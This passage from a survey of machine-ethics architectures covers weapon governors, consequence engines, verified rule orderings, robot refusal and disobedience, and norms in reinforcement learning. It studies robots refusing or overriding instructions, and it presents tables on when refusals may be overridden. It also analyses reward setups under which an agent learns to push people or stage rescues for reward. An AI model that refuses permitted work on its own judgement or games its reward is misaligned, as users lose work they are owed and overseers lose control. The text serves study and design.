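attack allowed only if (no c in C_F is true) ∧ (at least one c in C_O is true)

Under this rule, the aircraft flies past a lawful target unless it is obligated to attack.

An obligation in this design is therefore both a demand to fire and a condition for firing. The rule "enemy convoys must be engaged" is worded as a demand, but the governor checks it only after the controller has proposed an attack. If the controller never proposed one, the governor would not make the aircraft fire, and the obligation would go unmet. The demonstrations did not test this, because the controller proposed to attack every enemy target it identified. The governor can change the weapon or release position of a proposed attack, but on its own it can only send messages, such as a request for a new plan or a notice to friendly forces that a wounded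 or surrendering enemy needs to be taken prisoner.

In one demonstration, enemy soldiers gather for a funeral at a cemetery inside the zone where the aircraft is allowed to attack. The governor blocks the attack because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy is close to a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The convoy rule requires an attack, and the governor finds a release position that spares both buildings, although the bomb may kill the people in the taxi.

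All of these checks depend on the robot identifying its target correctly. The design relies on this eventually becoming possible, even in the confusion of battle. If a sensor error leads the robot to classify a farmer as a soldier, it won't apply the rules protecting civilians to him. Critics of autonomous weapons, including the roboticist Noel Sharkey, have argued that robots cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants.

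Arkin defended such systems to Robohub by arguing that they belong only in very narrow situations, such as clearing a building or countering snipers. He would restrict them to high-intensity wars between states, not counter-insurgency, and he agrees that nobody can yet encode all the laws of war. Narrow use reduces the number of rules a robot needs, but it helps less with identification, since a building soldiers are clearing may still have civilians in it.

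In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out that an ethical layer that only vetoes can evaluate only the actions the controller proposes, so it cannot prevent harm that comes from doing nothing. For a weapon, this limitation is mostly an advantage, because few people would want an ethical layer that could open fire when the controller had not proposed it.

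By then, Arkin had moved beyond the veto, in a medical project on Parkinson's disease. The disease can reduce facial movement, and the loss of expression can damage a patient's relationship with a carer. Arkin told Robohub that his group had built an *intervening* governor with rules taken from occupational therapy guides. If the patient and carer start shouting at each other, or one of them starts to leave the room, the robot steps in. In 2017 the group was testing the governor with people aged 50 or older, but not yet with patients.

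### A robot that intervenes

To step in before someone is hurt, a robot needs a prediction of what will happen if it doesn't. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built one that simulates the results of its possible actions for itself and for others nearby. They call the simulator a *consequence engine*. In their introductory example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground, and the engine scores the danger to each from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

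| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and to the left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and to the right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it moves right and bumps into her at low speed, which keeps her out of the hole. The engine scores standing still like any other action, so it doesn't favor inaction, much as in the inaction clause of Asimov's First Law.

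Winfield and colleagues tested the idea with e-pucks, small wheeled robots. The ethical robot, A, had to cross an arena of 220 by 180 cm with a virtual hole 60 cm square. A second robot, H, stood in for the person. It could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole. Every half second, A's engine simulated the next ten seconds for each of about 30 possible moves. A laptop ran the simulation, and a motion-tracking system supplied the robots' positions.

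The implementation used a score instead of the two-part rule. According to *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), the score was a weighted sum of how close an action would bring A to its goal, whether the action put A in danger, whether it put one of the "humans" in danger, and how close it would bring A to the "humans". A took the action with the highest score. Closeness to another robot counted for more than closeness to the goal, but it counted only while that robot was in danger.

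When A ran alone, it avoided the hole in every run. When H was heading for the hole, A left its route, drove close enough to trigger H's obstacle avoidance, and then continued to its goal. It succeeded every time, although Winfield and colleagues do not state the number of runs. This is good evidence that the mechanism works in real time. But the layout never changed, and the researchers had programmed the hole into A's model of the arena, so the trials did not test whether A could recognise a danger for itself.

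### Two robots in danger

Winfield and colleagues then added a second stand-in, H2, and started both at equal distances from the hole. In 33 runs, A rescued one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

In his account of the videos, *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, Winfield (2014) explains that A clearly had time to rescue one robot in those 14 runs. A would start towards one robot, detect the danger to the other, turn towards that one and arrive too late for either. The two demands had the same weight, so tiny differences in position decided which robot had the higher score, and A recalculated twice a second. Its controller was also *stateless*, meaning it stored nothing about what A had been doing a moment earlier. The successful rescues depended on luck, because the robots never started at exactly the same place and time, and sometimes the engine detected one danger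 early enough for A to finish that rescue first.

Rao and Georgeff recommended intentions for this problem. A robot that had stored "rescue H" as an intention would have kept going when H2 came into view. It would not have needed a reason to prefer H, because even a random choice would have worked if the robot stuck to it.

Winfield's group deliberately left out a rule for choosing between H and H2 because they wanted to test a balanced dilemma, and because Winfield thought ethicists, not engineers, should write such a rule. His point is fair when it comes to whom to save, but A's hesitation is a separate fault. People who disagree about whether A should save H or H2 can still agree that it shouldn't lose both by turning back and forth.

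In the score, A's duty to rescue is also only a term in a sum, so A has no stored obligation to mark as violated if it fails, and no basis for a repair such as calling for help. Once a rescue is no longer possible, A turns back towards its goal.

Giving a layer the power to start actions creates a risk that it will start harmful ones. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), a robot predicts which of several response buttons a person, again played by a second robot, is walking towards. If she is heading for the wrong one, the robot waves its arms and points out the right one. Otherwise it does not interfere. The paper reports that changing a single line of code made the robot competitive or aggressive instead. The robot can use the same ability to predict what would help someone to work out how to hinder her. Reversing the rule in a veto-only layer would be dangerous too, but the controller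 would still have to propose the harmful action.

### A strict order of rules

The e-puck's engine could test a whole grid of moves because its arena was small. A later version of the consequence engine, on humanoid Nao robots, sampled only some of the options, according to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018). Bremner and colleagues, also working with Nao robots, replaced the weighted sum with explicit rules in a BDI program. They used Asimov's laws as a familiar test code, without endorsing them, and added a fourth rule of their own:

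1. Keep the person away from danger.
2. Carry out the person's order.
3. Keep the robot away from danger.
4. If the person is still far from danger, prefer the plan in which the robot waits longest at the meeting point. If the person is close to danger, prefer the one with the shortest walk.

The robot applies each rule only if the earlier ones leave two tasks tied, and tasks tie when both are good enough. Suppose the danger threshold is 1.5 m. A task that keeps the person 1.6 m from a dangerous object ties with one that keeps her 2 m away, so the robot moves to the next rule. If both tasks bring her within 1.5 m, the robot chooses the one that keeps her further away. The thresholds are therefore part of the robot's ethics. If the designer sets the threshold for the person too low, the robot will treat risky plans as good enough and choose between them based on the order she gave.

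The layer usually chooses among tasks that the controller has suggested, but it can add others:

1. The controller suggests destinations, such as object A and object B.
2. The layer simulates each one, along with the person's likely path.
3. If every suggestion would leave the person too close to danger, the program adds a belief that it needs new tasks.
4. This belief triggers a planner, which picks three points on the person's path where the robot could get in her way.
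5. The layer simulates these as well, compares all five tasks and sends the best one to the part of the robot that controls its movements.

Danger to the person can thus trigger a plan even if none of the controller's proposed actions would help her. But the planner can only produce plans in which the robot stands in her way. Protecting someone from a falling shelf would require a different kind of plan, which someone would have to program.

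Bremner and colleagues describe one representative trial for each of five settings. Object A was dangerous and B was safe. When the stand-in walked towards A, the ethical robot cut it off and then went to B. In another trial, the stand-in also ordered the robot to go to A, and the robot intercepted the stand-in before obeying. Because the simulated walking times were inaccurate, the robot reached the stand-in from the side rather than head on. With the fourth rule switched on, the robot chose a point where it could wait longer and stood directly in the stand-in's path, though much closer to the danger.

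The layer also keeps a log, which Bremner and colleagues call an *ethical black box*. It records the tasks considered, their scores, the program's beliefs and the rule that fired. An investigator can use it to find out why the robot ignored an order, whereas the earlier weighted sum would have provided only a number.

The strict order resolves conflicts between rules, but not conflicts within a single rule. If two people are in equal danger, the first rule applies to both, and Bremner and colleagues note that Asimov's laws provide no way to choose between them. The trials included only one stand-in, so they did not test this case. Although the program is a BDI program, it uses no goals and selects the best task afresh about once a second. It therefore continues a rescue only while each new comparison favours it, which could allow hesitation like that seen in the e-puck.

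### What the model checker established

Bremner and colleagues claim that theirs is the first robot controller whose ethical reasoning has been formally verified. They used a *model checker*, a program that explores every possible run of a model. The checker supplied the ethical module with every combination of beliefs and comparison results, and confirmed three properties:

- The module never selects a task if another is better for the person's safety.
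- It selects a task that is worse for carrying out an order only if the alternative is worse for the person's safety.
- It selects a task that is more dangerous for the robot only if the alternative is worse for the person's safety or for the order.

With two tasks to choose from, the model had 1,192 states and each property took less than a minute to check. With three tasks, the researchers gave up after a week. They then assumed that if one task is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. The model still had 1,708,076 states, and each property took between 64 and 77 hours to check.

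In Alpern and Schneider's terms, these are safety properties, and a module that never selected any task would satisfy all three. Bremner and colleagues therefore checked a fourth property, that the module eventually selects some task. Without the consistency assumption, this property quickly failed. If task 1 beats task 2, task 2 beats task 3 and task 3 beats task 1, no task is best, so the module selects none. With the assumption, the property held, which matters at least as much as the other three results for a robot that has to rescue people.

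The proofs cover how the module chooses between tasks, but not how good those tasks are. If all three meeting points are too far away, the module can select the best of them, satisfy every property and still fail to stop the person. The proofs also don't cover the sensors, the simulator or the thresholds. Bremner and colleagues say that verification cannot show that an agent always does the right thing in an unpredictable world, only that it acts for the right reasons.

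The verification also has two narrower gaps. The checker examined a model generated from the Python code, and for full assurance Bremner and colleagues recommend a tool that checks Python directly. They also consider three tasks sufficient because the planner generates three meeting points, but in the rescue trials the module compared five tasks, including the two original destinations.

An earlier attempt shows why the link between model and robot matters. When researchers modelled the e-puck design on a five-by-five grid, the probabilities they calculated were very different from those in the experiments. Bremner and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to ethical code that was mixed in with the rest of the program. This is one reason they put their own ethical code in a separate module.

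### BDI architectures and governors since 2022

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a BDI agent that can explain both what it did and what it would refuse to do. The example is a rover that takes radiation readings in a nuclear waste store. An inspector can ask why it can't go to a certain point, and the agent tries out the instruction internally and reports that the point is too close to a storage drum. The design's safety limits work as prohibitions, but the duty to take readings is only one of the rover's goals. The rover could therefore explain a missed reading as a change of plan, but it has no separate way to represent it as an unmet obligation. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet implemented the design.

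*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a working system on a four-wheeled robot for nuclear inspection. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot, while a separate belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent monitors the distance readings. The agent's only rule is to stop the robot immediately if an obstacle is within 5 cm. Benjumea and colleagues verified both the agent and its connection to the rest of the system, then tested the robot in simulation and in a laboratory.

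The rule is worded as an obligation to stop, but a robot that never moves would comply with it, so in practice it prohibits driving on when something is too close. The broader safety requirement behind it was that the robot "shall maintain a safe distance from obstacles". If a forklift backs towards the robot, the robot may have to move away to maintain that distance, and an agent that can only stop it cannot make it do so. Benjumea and colleagues present the rule as a first example. The architecture could hold other rules, but as built it represents no obligation to start a task.

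A governor for robot arms, which Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026) describe in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, takes a written description of a task and uses a trained language model to estimate the probability that the task is unsafe. It combines this with two measures based on the spread of the model's probabilities:

risk = 0.6 × probability of "unsafe" + 0.2 × uncertainty + 0.2 × variance

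If the risk is below a threshold, the arm carries out the task, and otherwise it moves to a safe position. According to its introduction, the paper covers reasoning about obligations, but the published algorithm contains none. The algorithm can only allow the task or veto it in favor of this fixed fallback.

The governor is also an unreliable veto. Its language model classified about 73% of test descriptions correctly, but it labeled 419 of 1,285 unacceptable actions as acceptable. The arm tests were simulated, and the governor judges the wording of a task, not what is happening around the arm. If a patient asked for an inhaler and the governor wrongly scored the request as risky, the arm would retreat to its safe position, and the algorithm would not count the undelivered inhaler as a failure.

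## Assigned tasks and duties that arise on the way

A patient may ask a robot for her inhaler, only for the robot to retreat to a safe position instead. Whether the robot has wronged her depends on whether her request created a goal for it, an obligation to her, or both.

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, recall Cohen and Levesque's joke about a household robot called Willie. Its owner asks for a beer, and Willie agrees. Twenty minutes later there is no beer, and Willie says that it intended to bring one but decided to do something else. If the request gave Willie only a goal, this is a complete defence, because an agent may drop its own goals. An obligation explains why the owner has a right to complain, since Willie owes the beer to someone who was counting on it. A firmer intention would make Willie more reliable but would not explain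 that right.

An obligation alone would not be enough, because nothing in Willie's program would then fetch the beer. An instruction from someone entitled to give it is therefore best treated as creating an obligation to that person, which the robot adopts as a goal. This affects how a task can end:

- *The user cancels it.* The robot owes the task to her, so she can release it. It should then drop the goal too.
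- *The robot finds something better to do.* It cannot release itself. It needs a reason that outweighs the obligation, and it should tell the user.
- *The task proves impossible.* The robot has to give up the goal, but it should say so in time for the user to make other arrangements.

Some instructions create no obligation. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, by Briggs, Williams and colleagues, describes a robot that follows a stranger down the street because he asked it to, and another that follows a care home resident to her room when it is supposed to stay available in the common area. The stranger has no authority over the first robot. The resident has some claim on the second, but her request falls outside its current duties. The care robot's medicine entry, which at first had no deontic operator, therefore gets one if a nurse gave the instruction, but not if a passing visitor did.

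### From a request to a goal

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions that a robot should check before it accepts a directive, meaning a request or command:

1. *Knowledge.* Does the robot know how to do it?
2. *Capacity.* Is the robot physically able to do it?
3. *Goal priority and timing.* Can the robot do it right now?
4. *Social role and obligation.* Does the robot's role oblige it to do this?
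5. *Normative permissibility.* Would doing it violate a norm?

The conditions are worth distinguishing because the user can respond differently to each failure. She can charge a flat battery, wait for a busy robot to finish, or ask someone with more authority to repeat the order. A robot that fails one of the first three conditions may still accept that she has a claim on it, but one that cites the fourth denies that claim.

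Briggs and Scheutz formalise the last two conditions. The robot first infers from the person's words that she wants some result φ. If she is its superior, and φ is not reserved for administrators, her wanting φ obliges the robot to her. A further rule turns the obligation into a goal:

obl(robot, φ) ∧ ¬per(robot, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(robot, φ)

The robot adopts φ as a goal if it is obliged to bring φ about and is not permitted to leave it undone. In SDL the second condition would be redundant because it follows from the first. Here an obligation can coexist with a permission to ignore it, so "obl" means an obligation that other considerations can override.

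The demonstration has only one such consideration, safety. If φ might harm any agent, including the robot itself, the robot is permitted not to do it. This permission is weaker than a prohibition because it stops an order from producing the goal but would not stop the robot from pursuing the same goal if it had acquired it another way.

In the demonstration, a Nao robot stands at the edge of a surface and a person tells it to walk forward. The robot has no information about the edge yet, so it adopts the goal of walking forward. Its sonar then finds no support ahead, the goal fails, and the robot says that it cannot comply. When the person repeats the order, the robot already believes that there is no support, so it never adopts the goal and objects that walking is unsafe. The person then promises to catch it, and the robot walks when ordered again.

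The promise counted as an exception to the rule about harm, so the robot no longer had a reason to refuse. The published rules don't test whether such a promise is credible, so a malicious user could send the robot over the edge with a false one. Briggs and Scheutz call their demonstrations proofs of concept and say the approach needs more systematic evaluation.

Slavkovik and colleagues object that this procedure does not account for how a request could interfere with the robot's own schedule. This is unfair to the list, whose third condition concerns priority and timing. The objection applies better to the published rules, which do not show how the robot would weigh a new request against its existing work.

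### A household robot and a neglected baby

A robot may also receive an instruction that conflicts with a norm built into it. In McCarthy's (2004) story *The Robot and the Baby*, the household robot R781 works for Eliza, an addicted mother who neglects her 23-month-old son, Travis. R781 warns her that Travis will die if he gets no human love, and she tells it to love the baby itself. But the law requires household robots to avoid seeming like persons, in case children grow attached to them.

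Tufiş and Ganascia (2014), in *A Normative Extension for the BDI Agent Model*, use this episode to illustrate a BDI agent that can acquire norms while it runs. The agent handles a new norm in five steps:

1. *Acquiring.* It receives a message containing the norm and treats the sender as a trusted authority. It stores the norm along with the conditions under which it starts and ends.
2. *Instantiating.* If it believes that the norm has started and has not ended, it adds an active copy to a second store.
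3. *Checking.* It looks at the plans that would fulfil the norm. The norm is *strongly consistent* with the agent's other norms or intentions if every such plan is compatible with them, *weakly consistent* if at least one is, and *strongly inconsistent* if none is.
4. *Resolving.* If there is a conflict, it finds the largest sets of actions that do not contradict one another, and compares their consequences.
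5. *Internalising or breaking.* If following the norm has the better consequences, the agent adopts it. Otherwise it breaks the norm.

*Normative rational agents*, by Tufiş and Ganascia, describes an earlier and fuller version of the design. When an agent adopts a norm, an obligation to bring about p becomes a desire for p, and a prohibition of p becomes a desire for not-p. The agent then processes these desires in its ordinary BDI cycle.

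R781 starts with a prohibition on loving Travis and a desire that he be healthy. It stores Eliza's order as an obligation to love him. Because she gave no start or end time, the obligation applies at once and indefinitely. R781's only known way to heal Travis is to feed him, which requires loving him. It can love, feed and heal him, or it can refrain from loving him. Its beliefs rank the consequences of not loving someone as worse than those of healing him, so it chooses the first option and breaks the prohibition.

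The example shows how an order enters the agent's reasoning, but the outcome depends on the entry about consequences, which the designers supplied. The agent also accepts any order from Eliza as a norm, without a test like Briggs and Scheutz's fourth or fifth condition. No norm requires R781 to keep Travis alive, because his health is represented only as a desire. If R781 let him die, it would have disobeyed Eliza, but the program would not record any wrong to Travis.

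McCarthy's story has the same gap. R781 gives Travis's death a value of −0.883 and his believing that a robot is a person a value of −0.900. On those two figures alone, it would let him die. Eliza's order raises the value of pretending to love him to 0.902, which outweighs the −0.900 by 0.002. The manufacturer confirms that the order was decisive and adds that R781 would abandon Travis as soon as it calculated that he could survive without it. R781 never calls child welfare, because Eliza has forbidden it and informing the authorities about an owner has a value of −1.02.

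R781 saves Travis because his mother's angry remark happened to count as an instruction. A duty that arose from his condition would not have depended on what she said. R781 could not obey the instruction literally, since it cannot love anyone, so it decided to simulate love. A robot that stopped at the first two of Briggs and Scheutz's conditions would have truthfully reported that it could not comply, and Travis would have died.

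### Five agents in a search-and-rescue simulation

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, compared five ways of handling people in need whom the user did not mention. In their introductory example, a user tells a rescue vehicle to fetch John, and on the way the vehicle comes near another victim, Sheila. If it stops for her, it will miss John's deadline. Entering hazardous squares on the map violates a norm.

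- The *Amoral* agent drives straight to John, through the hazards.
- The *Utilitarian* agent also enters hazards, but turns aside for Sheila, and John dies.
- The *Deontic* agent goes to John by a route that avoids the hazards, and ignores everyone else.
- The *Utilitarian-Deontic* (UD) agent avoids the hazards and turns aside for Sheila, so John dies.
- The *Dutiful* agent avoids the hazards, passes Sheila because stopping would cost John his life, and picks up a third victim, Max, after it has reached John.

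All five use the same planner, which breaks a task such as "rescue John" into single steps. They differ only in how they change the list of steps while carrying it out. The Deontic agent replaces its next step if another available step leads to a normatively better state. The Utilitarian, UD and Dutiful agents look for waiting victims within five squares, provided that the vehicle has room, and calculate the utility of the state they would be in after picking one up:

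utility = 100 × rescued + 50 × on board − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

The UD agent makes the detour if two conditions hold:

detour allowed ∧ utility increases

The Dutiful agent adds a third:

detour allowed ∧ assigned task can still succeed ∧ utility increases

A detour is "allowed" if the extra victim is not in a hazard zone. The Utilitarian agent's rule, as published, also excludes victims in hazard zones, so its violations must differ from the UD agent's because the two agents take different routes.

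Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran every agent on the same 1,000 random scenarios. Each scenario had a 20-by-20 grid, five 4-by-4 hazard zones, a safe haven in one corner and five victims, one of them assigned by the user. The vehicle could carry two people and had 45 units of time to reach each victim. It completed its assigned task if it picked up the assigned victim in time and delivered that victim to the haven.

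In the first condition, entering a hazardous square took six units of time instead of one. The Deontic agent completed its assigned task in 81.3% of scenarios, compared with 72.6% for the Amoral agent, which pursued only that task. Driving around the hazards was often quicker than driving through them. The Dutiful agent completed its task in 81.2% of scenarios and rescued the most victims of the five agents. The Utilitarian agent had the lowest completion rate and the longest missions.

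The second condition removed the time penalty but still counted each entry as a violation. This separates the effect of obeying the norm from the effect of saving time:

| Agent | Stops for others | Avoids hazards | Protects the assignment | Assigned tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 1.000 |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 0.633 |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 0.811 |
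| UD | Yes | Yes | No | 0.507 |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.811 |

The Dutiful agent also rescued more people than the UD agent, an average of 1.540 against 1.361, and neither violated the norm in any scenario. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that protecting a commitment is a separate part of moral behaviour, which an agent does not get just by combining utility with constraints.

The gap is large, but the check on the assigned task may not explain all of it. The Dutiful agent is allowed only one extra rescue per mission. The UD agent has no such limit, so it can fill both places in its vehicle with other victims and leave no room for the assigned one. Testing a UD agent with the same limit would show how much of the gap is due to the check.

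The agents' utility calculation also covers only the state just after the pickup. A detour of five moves adds 50 points for the new passenger and subtracts 5 for time, but the calculation omits the 100 points lost if the delay means that the assigned victim dies later. An agent that looked further ahead might have kept to its assignment simply because doing so saves more people. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents should check the effects of a detour than that they should value commitments over outcomes.

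The table also shows that with no time penalty, the Amoral agent always succeeded, while the Deontic and Dutiful agents each failed in 189 scenarios. Most of these failures probably occurred because the assigned victim was inside a hazard zone, since these zones covered up to 80 of the 400 squares. The Dutiful agent puts its assignment ahead of other rescues but behind the prohibition on entering hazard zones, even when entering one has no practical downside.

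### What the simulation counts as a norm

The "deontic" part of these agents is a single prohibition on entering hazardous squares. Helping a stranger appears only in the utility formula, so an agent that drives past a dying victim gives up some points but breaks no rule. The study therefore tests whether an agent should interrupt an assigned task for a valuable opportunity, not whether it has a duty to rescue.

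Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe the assigned task as an explicit obligation, but they count only entries into hazardous squares as norm violations. The UD agent is therefore recorded as having no violations, even though it failed to do what the user had told it to do in 493 scenarios. If an instruction creates an obligation to the user, each of those failures was a violation, at least where the agent could have succeeded.

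To test a duty to rescue, a designer would need to add a norm, such as "rescue any victim you can reach safely", and count a violation for each victim the agent passes. An agent that left Sheila behind would then have violated one obligation to fulfil another, and the designer would have to specify how the two compare. The Dutiful agent needs no such comparison because its rule always puts the assignment first. It would drive past three strangers trapped together if stopping for them meant that John would die.

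Muñoz-Avila and colleagues point out that their rules are specific to this domain because they refer to victims, hazards and movement. A designer would have to write new rules for any other setting, and the researchers leave testing such rules to future work. They also say that their four mechanisms are not a complete account of moral reasoning, and that the five agents do not form a scale from less to more moral.

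### Whether a robot should depart from its task

Designers disagree about whether a robot should set aside an instruction on its own judgement or stop and ask. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues for more independence, using the example of guide dogs, which are trained to refuse a command to go forward when a vehicle is coming. A guide robot might also foresee that the next turn, though safe, leads to a crossing its handler cannot manage. If it proposed another route before turning, it would depart from her instruction but still take her where she wants to go.

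Such cases are relatively easy because departing from the order serves the person who gave it. Slavkovik and colleagues describe a harder one, in which a patient asks a nurse robot for a glass of water while another patient nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest. The first patient gains nothing if the robot leaves her to help the second. They think it should still do so, and few people would disagree, since she can wait for the water.

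The argument for asking is that the robot may be mistaken or may lack information the user has. Briggs and colleagues illustrate this by rewriting Asimov's *Runaround*, in which two engineers send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium. In their version, Speedy reports that vapours near the deposit could damage it. An engineer explains that both engineers may die without the selenium, and Speedy goes. Speedy's report gave the engineers a chance to choose a safer deposit, without putting them in danger as an outright refusal would have.

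*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026), a mathematical model of a human leader and an assistant that follows, also emphasises that the assistant has to model the person's knowledge and intentions to assess the risk accurately. A handler who has not noticed a car needs a different response from a surgeon who has already considered a danger and accepted it.

Asking has drawbacks, however. Mirsky notes that people may find frequent questions intrusive. The user may also be out of reach, or may be the source of the problem, as Eliza was. Briggs and colleagues cite evidence that when a robot asks for clarification of a clearly wrong order, the question can have a bad influence on the person who gave the order and on bystanders. They therefore recommend a clear refusal in such cases. Questions are more useful when the robot is unsure whether the order is wrong.

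A robot can also object and still leave the decision to the user. In experiments that Briggs and colleagues describe, participants told a Nao robot to knock down towers of soda cans, including a red one it had apparently just built. The robot protested about the red tower and knocked it down only after repeated orders. If other towers were still standing when it protested, nearly all participants sent it to those first. Between a third and a half ended the task before the robot ran out of refusals. But a human operator controlled the robot, which did no moral reasoning. The results show that people respond to a robot's objections, which helps only if the objections are sound.

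Slavkovik and colleagues would let users override some refusals and not others:

| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task is not feasible | No |
| It is unsafe for the user | Yes |
| It is unsafe for the surroundings, including other people | No |
| It is unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| It is inefficient | In an emergency |

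A person who overrides a robot's refusal to violate a norm must understand which norm it will violate and accept liability. Slavkovik and colleagues allow such overrides because they regard machines as tools that extend a person's will.

Two entries in the table are hard to defend. The guide dog's refusal protects its user, so the table would let her override it, yet elsewhere in the paper Slavkovik and colleagues say she should not have that choice in this case. The difference may be that she cannot see the car, and people cannot accept a risk they are unaware of. The other entry concerns unethical orders, such as the paper's example of an order to send phishing emails. The user may not override a refusal that protects bystanders from physical danger, because bystanders cannot consent to it, but the people who receive the emails have not consented either. A user who accepts liability may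 compensate them afterwards, but does not gain a right to harm them.

A care home can remove much of this disagreement by deciding in advance which duties come before an assigned task. If the robot's role includes reporting falls, a nurse's instruction to deliver medicine is already subject to that duty. A robot that stops for a fall is then doing its job and does not need to ask first. It should still tell the nurse that the medicine will be late.

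When no rule applies, asking a person is the better default, as long as an answer can arrive before the robot loses one of its options. Suppose that at 19:40 a resident who seems confused but has not fallen asks the robot to stay with her. The medicine is due at 20:00 and the journey takes four minutes, so the robot can message a nurse and stay until 19:56 before it has to choose between staying and leaving. It also needs a rule for what to do if no answer has come by then.

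## Obligations in trained agents

The robots described so far act on rules or scores written by their designers. Other agents learn their behaviour. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions and receives a number, the *reward*, after each one. The program's *policy* selects an action in every state, and training gradually adjusts it to make the total reward as large as possible. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later.

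A trained agent's reward serves as its goal. An agent that receives a reward of 1 for delivering a package learns to deliver packages, even if that goal isn't written in its program. Norms have no natural counterpart in training, so the designer can either add them to the reward or keep them in a separate component.

Lisa Dargasz compares these options in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, using a robot that carries packages over a narrow bridge. If it collides with someone, that person may fall into the river. People also fall in by accident, and they drown unless the robot pulls them out. The robot has a goal (deliver the package), a prohibition (do not push anyone in) and an obligation (rescue anyone in the water). The simplest version puts all three into the reward: 1 for a delivery, −1 for pushing someone in, and 1 for getting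 everyone out of the water.

### The price of a violation

Suppose the robot is five moves from its destination and someone is standing in its way. It can push past, which sends the person into the river on the first move, and deliver the package on the fifth. Or it can wait three moves for the person to leave and deliver on the eighth. Leaving rescues aside, a discount factor of 0.9 gives these totals:

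| Reward for delivery | Push past | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 + 0.66 = −0.34 | 0.48 |
| 10 | −1 + 6.56 = 5.56 | 4.78 |

The robot learns to wait when the delivery reward is 1 and to push past the person when it is 10. The break-even point is about 5.6. The designer only made deliveries more valuable and left the prohibition unchanged. Uncertainty has a similar effect. If a collision sends the person into the water only one time in ten, the expected penalty falls to 0.1. Pushing past is then worth 0.56, which is more than waiting is worth, even with the original delivery reward.

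A large enough penalty solves this example. If the delivery reward is 10 and the fall is certain, any penalty above 1.78 makes the robot wait. Dargasz describes a method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that finds the smallest weight on the moral rewards for which every optimal policy is also morally optimal. But the designer must recalculate the weight whenever the task reward changes, and the guarantee holds only if each action has a single predictable result. Pushes and rescues are also still scored on the same scale, so the reward for a rescue can outweigh the penalty for a push.

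Rewarding the robot for fulfilling an obligation creates another problem, because the robot can cause the emergency itself. Pushing someone into the water brings a penalty of 1, and pulling them out on the next move earns 0.9, for a net loss of 0.1. If the designer doubled the reward for rescues, the same sequence would earn a net 0.8. An obligation to rescue people doesn't give anyone a reason to put them in danger. A penalty for each step that someone spends in the water would represent the obligation better.

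Researchers still propose objectives that subtract penalties from rewards. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, use the following value at each step, which they discount and add up over time:

task reward − β × norm violation

The number β sets how heavily violations count, so a large enough task reward can outweigh them. Batzorig and colleagues also propose a filter that corrects each action before the robot carries it out. It chooses the action u that minimises

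(u − proposed action)² + η × norm violation

The filter is described as changing the action only as much as necessary to make it acceptable, but it does so only if η is large enough. Suppose the speed limit in a corridor is 3 km/h, the controller proposes 5 km/h, and the violation is the excess speed. With η = 2, the filter outputs 4 km/h, which still breaks the limit. To slow the robot to 3 km/h, η must be at least 4, or at least 12 if the controller proposes 9 km/h.

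### What a shield leaves undone

A designer can block forbidden actions instead of penalising them, using a filter called a *shield*. A *pre-shield* removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses, while a *post-shield* checks the agent's choice and replaces it if necessary. A reliable shield that blocks pushing would prevent a delivery robot from pushing someone, however large the reward for the delivery.

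However, the shield does not make the robot rescue someone who has fallen into the river by accident. If the robot is rewarded only for deliveries, going straight to a destination five moves away is worth 0.66, and a rescue that takes four extra moves lowers this to 0.43. Neither route includes a forbidden move, so the shield allows both, and the robot learns to take the shorter one and leave the person to drown.

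The designer could add a constraint that nobody may drown. Dargasz points out that strict limits on both pushing and drowning may leave the robot with no permissible action, for example when it can reach one person in time only by pushing another. She also considers a case where people cannot get out of the water but never drown. The duty to rescue them then has no deadline, so a safety constraint cannot enforce it. She suggests treating a rescue as a change of task rather than a restriction on the delivery.

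### Normative supervisors

In 2021, Emery Neufeld and colleagues introduced a *normative supervisor*, which keeps the norms in a rulebook outside the reward. It works in three steps:

1. It translates the current state and the applicable norms into a defeasible deontic logic, in which exceptions and stronger rules can override a conclusion.
2. A theorem prover works out which actions comply.
3. The supervisor filters out the rest, acting as a post-shield.

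The designer can include obligations as well as prohibitions in the rules, rank them, and change a rule without retraining the agent. But a filter that judges single moves needs a definition of which moves count as fulfilling an obligation. For example, "Rescue the person" does not specify whether the robot should go left or right.

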